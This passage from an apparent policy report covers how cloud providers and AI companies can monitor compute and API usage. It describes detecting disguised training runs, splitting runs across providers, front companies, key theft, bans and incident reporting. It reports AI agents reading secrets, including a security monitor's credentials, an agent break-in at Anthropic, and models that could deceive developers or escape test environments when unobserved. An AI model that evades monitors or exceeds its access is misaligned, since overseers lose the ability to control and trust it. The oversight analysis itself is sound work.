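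That protection lasts only while agents have no access to those servers. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but a monitor is much less trustworthy once the program it monitors has its credentials.

The safest record to compare against is one that somebody else keeps. An agent with full control of a company's cloud account may be able to delete the logs stored there and turn off future logging, but it normally can't change the cloud provider's own count of rented machines, because the provider needs that count for billing.

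## What can cloud providers see of hidden AI training or unauthorised computing?

A cloud company's count of rented machines is as useful for investigating a customer as for investigating an agent, because neither can edit it. The company also measures how the machines behave to keep them running. It can infer a lot about a job from these records without opening the customer's files.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what data compute providers collect, using published privacy policies and interviews with six providers.

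| Record | Why the provider keeps it | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, network address, times of access | Billing and fraud checks | By giving false details |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Maintenance | By changing the program, usually at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory work | Tuning the service, at some providers | The same way |
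| Code, data and model settings | Providers normally neither keep nor inspect them | |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a group of machines, and sometimes charge for it. This traffic and the connections between the chips can help a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one for users. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so the customer orders fast connections between them, but little data needs to leave the building during the run. Chips that answer users' questions exchange data with the internet all day.

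### Why the largest training runs can't hide

Rules on AI training usually count operations, which are single multiplications or additions. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ of them and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100. The run then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

If a customer this large pays $2 per chip-hour instead of the $3 assumed earlier, the bill comes to about $139 million. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or nearly 130 million chip-hours, which implies about half as much useful work from each chip.

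A provider is unlikely to overlook a customer who wants thousands of linked chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that such customers generally have to request the chips in advance and negotiate with sales staff. The order would therefore be the first warning, before any training starts.

The signal weakens quickly as projects get smaller. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the thresholds in the table below. The other columns repeat the calculation above.

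| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, and a US executive order rescinded in January 2025 | 69 million | $139 million | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 6.9 million | $14 million | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | A ban on larger training runs, in a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 320 |
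| 10²³ | A ban on larger fine-tuning runs, in the same proposal | 69,000 | $139,000 | 32 |

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can cost far less than even the last row. Under a standard formula, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. This is 29 chip-hours, or $58.

Chip-hours are also a poor guide to what a running model is doing. A popular chatbot may use as many chips as a large training run, while a stolen model could run on only eight chips. Because the hourly price is the same whatever the chips do, billing records show the maximum computing a customer could have used for one training run, but not whether that run took place.

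### What the proposals would record

Egan and Heim proposed filling part of this gap with a know-your-customer scheme, modelled on the rules that make banks check their clients' identities. The scheme would apply to customers whose computing exceeds a threshold. The provider would record the customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, and the general purpose of the work. It would then watch for use that didn't fit that purpose, such as signs of training on chips rented to run a finished model. It would also report customers who match a government list of high-risk traits, such as unclear funding or an unusually large request.

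If the customer's total needs weren't clear at the start, the provider would get warnings as chip-hours accumulated, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In the 90-day run above, these warnings would come on days 45 and 72, so the second would come 18 days before the customer reached the threshold. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days, and the second warning would come less than six days before the threshold. The provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check.

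Some of these warnings would be false. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers also run experiments. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training a model that large.

They also suggest that identity checks could stop an AI agent from renting computers to copy itself, because it would have to pass as a legitimate company. But an agent that needed only eight chips would fall far below a threshold meant for the largest training runs, so the main scheme wouldn't check it.

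Heim and colleagues' 2024 proposal adds automatic monitoring. Customers would declare what they were running, the provider would compare the declaration with its measurements, and staff would investigate unclear cases. This is similar to matching use to approved jobs, as described earlier, except that the provider is an outside company. To protect privacy, the provider could tell the government only about customers it had reasonable grounds to suspect. It could also pause a run that exceeded its approved limit.

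*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed gathering evidence from the chips used for training. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a copy of whatever model weights were in memory, and developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector where those weights came from. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

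Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of a company's chips had saved weights from an undeclared run, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99 percent of the time. However, inspectors would discover the violation only when they checked the chips, which might be after the run had finished.

### What illicit mining can teach

Detecting cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for detecting hidden training. Miners repeat the same kind of calculation to earn digital money, and a miner who uses someone else's cloud account leaves the owner to pay. In the ROME case, network traffic revealed the mining.

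Processor activity is another possible sign, besides network traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that used counters built into processors to detect covert cryptocurrency mining. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners might escape detection by mining less, but would then earn less. Developers who disguise training face a similar trade-off, because the disguise makes the run slower or less effective.

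Cryptocurrency mining is easier to police than AI training in one respect. Few companies rent AI chips to mine, so mining that the account's owner didn't request is probably a sign that somebody is misusing the account. Many customers train models legitimately, so a provider that detects training still has to find out whether the customer declared it and whether any rule forbids it.

### How well can measurements identify training?

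Training a large model uses power in a distinctive pattern that repeats about once a second, as the chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Running a model uses power less regularly because requests arrive at random and take different amounts of work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study by Patel and colleagues that found the same contrast for language models in cloud data centres. Because training chips reach peak power together, a data centre built for training has about 3 percent of its power capacity to spare, compared with 21 percent for one that runs models.

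Three experiments in 2026 tested whether such differences could expose hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

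| Experiment | Conditions | Ordinary work | Deliberately disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, with one set of readings per second | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work mistaken for training | 43–87% correct on the hardest disguises, when the classifier hadn't seen them before |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, running a model and non-AI work | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at it |
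| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data only | At least 96% of training runs caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of the best-hidden runs caught over a day, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

These results suggest that a provider could recognise training within seconds or minutes instead of waiting weeks for chip-hours to accumulate. Rahman and Tajdari's test also included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, so the classifier had to distinguish training from other work that uses chips heavily. It caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised runs that used several chips at once, as any large training run does.

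But training made up 62 percent of the runs in that test, and undeclared training should be much rarer on a real cloud. If one job in 1,000 were undeclared training and the rest involved no training, only about 3 percent of alarms from a classifier with the same error rates would be correct. Heim and colleagues raised a similar concern about earlier classifiers with 95 percent accuracy, because a false alarm could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. The provider could avoid most such mistakes by checking only customers who rent thousands of linked chips. It would miss small fine-tuning jobs, but most of those would fall below the thresholds in the table above.

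The facility meter detects training by its regular rhythm, so other programs with a similar rhythm would also set it off. Nobody has yet tried Kimpson and colleagues' method on a real data centre with many chips.

A developer who disguises a training run to hide it from a classifier would make it even more obvious in the billing records, because the disguised run takes longer or needs more computing. Disguise reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most successful disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result. If these penalties also applied to a very large run, the $139 million bill would rise to between $190 million and $510 million.

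How much the readings can be trusted depends on who controls the machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system, so the provider's readings should be reliable. But a company that owns its data centre could send a regulator false readings. The other two experiments measure electricity from outside the chip partly for this reason, although someone still has to install the equipment and protect it from tampering.

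### Splitting a run between providers

A developer can also divide the work so that no provider sees a run above the threshold. If five providers split the 10²⁶-operation run equally, each sells about 14 million chip-hours for $28 million. None would get the 50 percent warning, although each would still know it had a very large customer. With 100 accounts, each would spend only $1.4 million and be much harder to pick out.

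Heim and colleagues argue that it would be difficult for a developer to stay below a computing threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few companies can supply even a share that large. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold, which a developer could split between two providers.

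A developer could also use the providers one after another. For example, it could rent 32,000 chips for ten days from each of nine companies, so that each sees only a ninth of the total computation. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed. By the first measure, a cluster of 32,000 linked chips would stand out on its first day.

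If the parts run at the same time, they have to exchange results, and a provider might notice how much data they send and to which addresses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that detecting this will be hard unless providers share information, because newer training methods exchange data much less often. Rahman's simulations suggest that training spread over many small sites could exceed every current threshold, but at a higher cost. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and investigating large purchases, since such a project would still have to buy a lot of hardware and employ many people.

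Front companies create the same problem even within one provider, because one developer can appear as several customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask who ultimately owns each customer and whether it is renting the machines to someone else. The provider could also link accounts by payment details and network addresses, as investigators did with distillation campaigns.

Comparing customers across providers is harder, because US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. But it can match only what the providers record, so it would probably miss the link between two front companies with different names, owners and addresses.

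### Where the law stands

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report transactions that they knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A company that strongly suspected this but chose not to investigate could be treated as having known.

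The proposal relied on a January 2021 executive order on identity checks to combat hacking and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the government rescinded in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025.

Congress has been considering whether export controls on advanced chips should also cover renting them. Under current law, a Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to use one over the internet. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict such access when it poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July,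 when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

If the bill became law, a cloud company would need to know who its customers were to obey the restrictions. That might lead to better identity records, but a power to control access wouldn't in itself require the company to look for hidden training.

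The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have compute thresholds in force, but they place duties on developers. The EU law requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California requires transparency and incident reports from developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations, with penalties of up to $1 million. Compute providers' records could help check whether a developer had reported honestly, a role Heim and colleagues recommend for providers.

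### Privacy, cost and private data centres

Customers could reasonably object on privacy grounds even if nobody reads their data, because chip-hours and network traffic could reveal when a company is training its next model and how large it is. Competitors and foreign governments would like to know this. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments might misuse access to such records. They suggest limiting reports to suspected violations and using confidential computing, in which special hardware lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else. Developers still have to show that confidential computing works well for large training runs.

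The cost of checking customers depends mostly on how many of them the rules cover. Egan and Heim expect a threshold for the largest models to affect only a handful of customers, at providers that can afford the checks. The Commerce Department's broader 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on all foreign customers, however little computing they used. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized companies, was among those that commented on it (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, which suggests how expensive customer checks could become.

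Export controls on remote access would add another kind of expense. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems on nearly twenty years of not treating cloud computing as an export.

Customers who dislike the rules could move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim reply that American companies own most of the large data centres and the United States could withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. They also want international standards like those against money laundering, because they expect rules in one country alone to push customers abroad over time. Heim and colleagues are less sure that governments would cooperate, since some might use lighter rules to attract business.

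Private data centres are the most serious gap. Several leading AI developers own their computers or have close financial ties to the company that supplies them, so the people who keep the records may also want the training run to go ahead. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases. Rahman notes that the buildings are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity and are visible from satellites. But that shows only that the computers exist. To find out whether they are training an undeclared model, a regulator would need its own measurements, such as readings from a power meter on the building's supply cable.

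## Who acts on an alarm, and what do monitoring and mistakes cost?

Whoever holds the measurements also has to decide how to respond when they look abnormal. A provider can slow an account's traffic, ask the customer for identification, suspend the account, or warn the customer, other companies or the government. The right choice depends on what seems to be happening. If a key has been stolen, the provider should tell its owner at once, because the owner can say whether the traffic is legitimate. But warning someone who is running a distillation campaign would help them work out how the provider detected their accounts.

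Slowing an account's traffic does little harm if the alarm is false. The thief who robbed the three Mexican developers spent about $1,700 an hour on an account that normally used 25 cents an hour. If Google had limited the account to twice its normal rate until the owners replied, a 12-hour wait would have cost them about $6 instead of $20,400. The same limit would have disrupted an honest customer's product launch for a day, but the customer would have kept the account.

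### How quickly companies responded to thefts

Most published response times come from victims, many of them Google customers. Some had put a Google Maps key in their websites' public code, as Google had instructed. Google later gave the same keys access to its Gemini models, according to a Truffle Security researcher interviewed in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026).

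The other cases in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, a forum post called *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), and a list of complaints on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

| Customer | Normal bill or limit | Fraudulent charges | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod Danan, head of an interview-preparation company | At most $50 a month | $10,138 | An email about a $3,000 charge; another $5,000 followed within five minutes |
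| Jesse Davies, AI consultant in Australia | A budget of about $7 and a cap of $1,400 | About $18,400 | He found the bill when he woke up |
| A family tyre shop in Brazil | Not stated | $14,000 | An automatic alert two hours after the attack; billing data took ten |
| Unnamed customer | Not stated | $18,596 | One email at 11 p.m., when the charges stood at $975 |

In the last case, Google's detector flagged the theft when the thief had spent only 5 percent of the final amount. Google sent an email but left the key working, so the thief could spend the remaining $17,600. The victims reported these cases themselves, and people who got a quick refund have less reason to post, so the cases probably make Google look slower than it usually is.

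Google first refused Danan a refund, saying it had found no evidence of fraud. It refunded him and another customer after the technology site The Register published their stories. A third customer wrote *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* about a key made for Maps in 2018.

### What the default limits were in 2026

Some customers had a limit but misunderstood it. One told Johnson that a cap should have stopped any bill above $250. Google automatically raises that cap, to as much as $100,000, once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. A thief's spending alone might push an account past $1,000. Google treats this cap as separate from the ones customers can set for their own projects, and told The Register it would keep the automatic increases.

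OpenAI removed its hard caps on API spending during the year and brought them back on 22 July, according to *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026), a post by Torii, which sells subscription-management software. AWS can cap a single agent run on Bedrock. Each company's limit covers only what that company bills, and each Google Cloud spending cap applies to only one service in one project.

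A low default cap would have prevented nearly all the losses of most victims in the table, but it would also cut off honest customers whose use grows. In Donald's *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, a post on Google's forum, one such customer objected to the caps and asked why Google couldn't simply charge for whatever he used. A cap can also block calls before the customer reaches it. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded* (2026), a customer had used ¥9,089 of a ¥20,000 cap when Google began refusing the project's calls, and it was still refusing them 15 hours later.

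### Who pays for stolen use

Victims have very little recourse to recover what AI services bill them, according to Unit 42. That weakens the provider's incentive to look for theft. Suppose a thief uses $10,000 of tokens that cost the provider $4,000 to produce. The provider gains $6,000 if the victim pays and loses $4,000 if it gives a refund. Even if the provider doesn't want any theft, this can affect how many engineers it assigns to detection. Bad publicity and bankrupt customers give it more reason to look for theft, and so does a shortage of processors, because stolen tokens then displace paid work.

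Payment cards posed the same problem decades ago. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, so banks and shops bear nearly all the loss and have reason to prevent it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputes over cash machines. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and fraud spread. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

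The card rules may not protect someone like Danan, since the thief used his API key and Danan had agreed to let Google charge his card. But if API keys had full protection, customers would have less reason to guard them, and one whose own agent had run up a large bill could blame a thief. Often a third company is at fault. In November 2026 the hosting company Railway disclosed that hackers had stolen its customers' AI keys and run up $740,000 in charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026). Neither the customers nor the AI companies had leaked those keys.

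A compromise would have the customer pay up to a limit they had chosen, or up to the moment the provider's alarm went off, and have the provider pay the rest. The unnamed customer in the table would then have owed about $1,000 and Davies at most $1,400. Google has already accepted something similar for cryptocurrency mining. In 2023 it offered customers of its paid security service up to $1 million to cover their costs if the service failed to detect the mining, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*. A similar promise about stolen keys would make a provider pay for charges that its alarms were too slow to prevent.

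### How often do companies ban the wrong people?

A provider that pays for the thefts it misses will probably suspend more accounts, and some of them will belong to honest customers. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. The latest figures below come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the others come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same page.

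| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals on appeal rose 25-fold. This suggests that a larger share of the bans fell on honest people, although Anthropic may also have become more willing to grant appeals.

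The 42,000 reversals are 0.4 percent of the 11.4 million bans, but this can't be taken as the error rate because many banned users don't appeal. Someone who ran a thousand fake accounts won't appeal most of those bans, and many honest people give up. If one wrongly banned customer in five appealed successfully, 210,000 bans were mistakes. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans came from usage patterns and how many from content, location or payment details, so readers can't tell from these figures how accurate any one signal is.

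For a business, waiting for a reply to an appeal may do more damage than the ban itself. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company will reply as soon as possible but gives no deadline. People with banned personal accounts can usually still export their data. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites reports of a company whose whole organisation lost access to Claude at once, and warns that billing and administrators' access may be handled separately from the ban.

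Suspension can also harm the victim of a theft. An independent developer exposed a Gemini key for a few hours on 30 April 2026, and a thief spent about $1,924 overnight on an account that normally used $5 a day or less. Google suspended the project, according to the developer's *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse* (2026). Cancelling only the leaked key would have stopped the thief and left the project running.

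### Identity checks

Asking for identification is a milder response than a ban, at least for people who have the right documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card with a photo, but not digital licences, photocopies, student cards or temporary paper documents. An honest customer whose only identification is a digital licence, or who is still waiting for a replacement card, would fail. People can try more than once, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, but that doesn't help someone without an accepted document.

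It is hard to tell how many people this affects. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic hasn't specified which uses require a check. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the company hasn't disclosed what share of users will face one. Persona, an outside company, processes the documents and selfies, so each check also adds to a store of sensitive data that a thief might want.

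Identity checks should work best against bulk fraud. A campaign with 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 convincing identities, or would have to buy accounts that had already passed them. The checks do almost nothing about stolen keys, because those keys belong to real customers.

### What usage records reveal about people and companies

Reading usage records is less intrusive than reading conversations, but the records aren't anonymous. Times of use can show when a person works, sleeps and goes on holiday. The kind of metadata Anthropic used to identify particular DeepSeek researchers could also identify a journalist or a dissident.

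These records also contain company secrets. If an app uses 2,000 tokens for each question and its account uses 40 million a day, its users ask about 20,000 questions a day. The model provider, which may sell a competing app, can track that number from week to week.

US law protects usage records less than the text of conversations. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in the 1970s, people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the court has since made exceptions, most notably in 2018 for records of a mobile phone's location. Courts now ask how revealing the data is, how much it covers and whether people can avoid creating it. Token counts are more like dialled numbers than a diary, but years of exact times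 and network addresses would start to resemble location records.

In the EU, records linked to an identifiable person count as personal data even if they contain no text. A company needs a legal ground for using them, such as preventing fraud, and may not keep them longer than it needs them. A business customer's totals mostly fall outside EU data protection law, so the customer has to rely on its contract for protection.

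The case for closer monitoring is that companies must keep many of these records anyway to send bills, and the alternative is often to read people's messages. But closer monitoring requires more detailed records, longer storage and comparison between companies, and governments can then request the resulting data. Anthropic says the government requests it receives may cover non-content records. For AI monitoring in general, De Mello Barreto suggests searching only for signs of catastrophic misuse defined in advance, deleting data after a fixed period, and forbidding the police to use it for anything else. Such a narrow search would protect privacy well but exclude ordinary key theft, which is what billing data detects best.

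Few of these objections apply when a customer monitors its own keys or an AI company monitors its own agents. The records of a hacking test contain nothing about anyone's private life, and keeping them for a long time is useful because Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its own agents.

### When must a company tell the government?

No general rule makes a company report a stolen key or a looping agent, and the new AI laws cover much rarer events. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the duty begins only when a company puts the model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says that an unreleased internal research model was the main driver of the July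 intrusion. The rule may therefore not cover new models while their developers are still testing what they can do.

California's SB 53 can apply before a model is released because its threshold is based on training compute. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The July intrusion injured nobody, so whether it qualified would depend largely on how a court read the deception clause.

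A federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment, with no need to show a catastrophic risk. The post also notes that a drop in reports would be hard to interpret. Reports would fall if developers trained models not to escape, but also if models learned to try only when nobody was watching.

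*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead tie the duty to report to the developer's own claims. A developer would write a "national security case" for a model before deploying it, then report any event that weakened one of the claims in that case. If the developer had claimed that it would notice stolen access within an hour, it would have to report a theft that went unnoticed for three weeks. Usage records could provide that kind of evidence, but the rule would again not cover an internal model unless "deployment" included internal use.

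Voluntary promises leave the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level provides, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about models that posed serious unmitigated risks. Both notices depend on what a model can do, so an alarm about how someone is using it doesn't trigger them.

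### Should AI companies file reports as banks do?

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a customer's transactions look criminal. De Mello Barreto treats the banking law as a possible model for AI companies, partly because the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. A reporting duty would help when people banned by one AI company move to another.

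FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and another 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed banks about 2017 and found that their staff had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that tracked police follow-up, the police followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. If that share held across all the surveyed banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. The institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports.

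Critics and defenders interpret the official figures differently. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that 275 criminal investigations by the US tax agency began with a report, and compares that number with the 28.7 million reports of every kind. FinCEN's percentages imply that those 275 began with suspicious activity reports, so the fairer comparison is with the 4.8 million reports of that kind, or one investigation per 17,500 reports. The estimate also covers only one of the 464 agencies that can search the database.

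FinCEN's best evidence that the reports are useful is that the main suspect in 88.6 percent of the tax agency's new investigations already appeared in a report, though only 11.7 percent of investigations started from a report. The reports, like link analysis of AI accounts, seem much better for adding to a known case than for revealing a new one. Even the 88.6 percent figure overstates the reports' value, because anyone who handles a lot of cash will appear in the cash reports, guilty or not.

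Copying this system for AI could easily produce more suspicious activity reports than the original. If Anthropic filed one for every account it banned, it would file 22.8 million a year at the early 2026 rate, almost five times as many as all American financial institutions file together. Banks told the Bank Policy Institute that each report takes about 21 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At that rate Anthropic would need about 240,000 full-time staff. Software could write the reports, but somebody would still have to read them. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* warns that AI agents will increase the number of bank reports without necessarily improving them.

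Three features of the banking rules would be particularly bad to copy:

- **Fixed thresholds.** The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent a year since 2014, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). A threshold in tokens would go out of date much faster.
- **Missing feedback.** Police agencies usually don't record which reports helped them, so FinCEN can't tell the banks, as GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found. An AI company in that position would have no confirmed cases with which to improve its detector.
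- **Secrecy.** Banks may not tell customers that they have reported them. With a stolen API key, the customer is the victim and needs to know first.

A duty to report only what a company happens to find may also lead some companies not to look, De Mello Barreto warns. The law on images of child sexual abuse imposes this kind of duty, yet Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Software made 12,614 of them by matching files to known illegal images. That method doesn't carry over directly to usage records, because a token count can't be illegal in itself. The closest equivalent would be to look for a payment card or network address from a confirmed theft.

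Banks can also report stolen transfers to FinCEN's rapid-response programme, which is faster than filing the usual reports. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen transfers to the programme. Its partners froze half of the money and returned $95.5 million to victims. An AI company can't recover tokens after a thief has used them, but it can cancel the key, and it could tell other providers the same day which card and address the thief used. Banks have a legal channel for sharing information about suspected laundering. More than 7,200 institutions have registered for it, but only about 1.4 percent of suspicious activity reports mention it.
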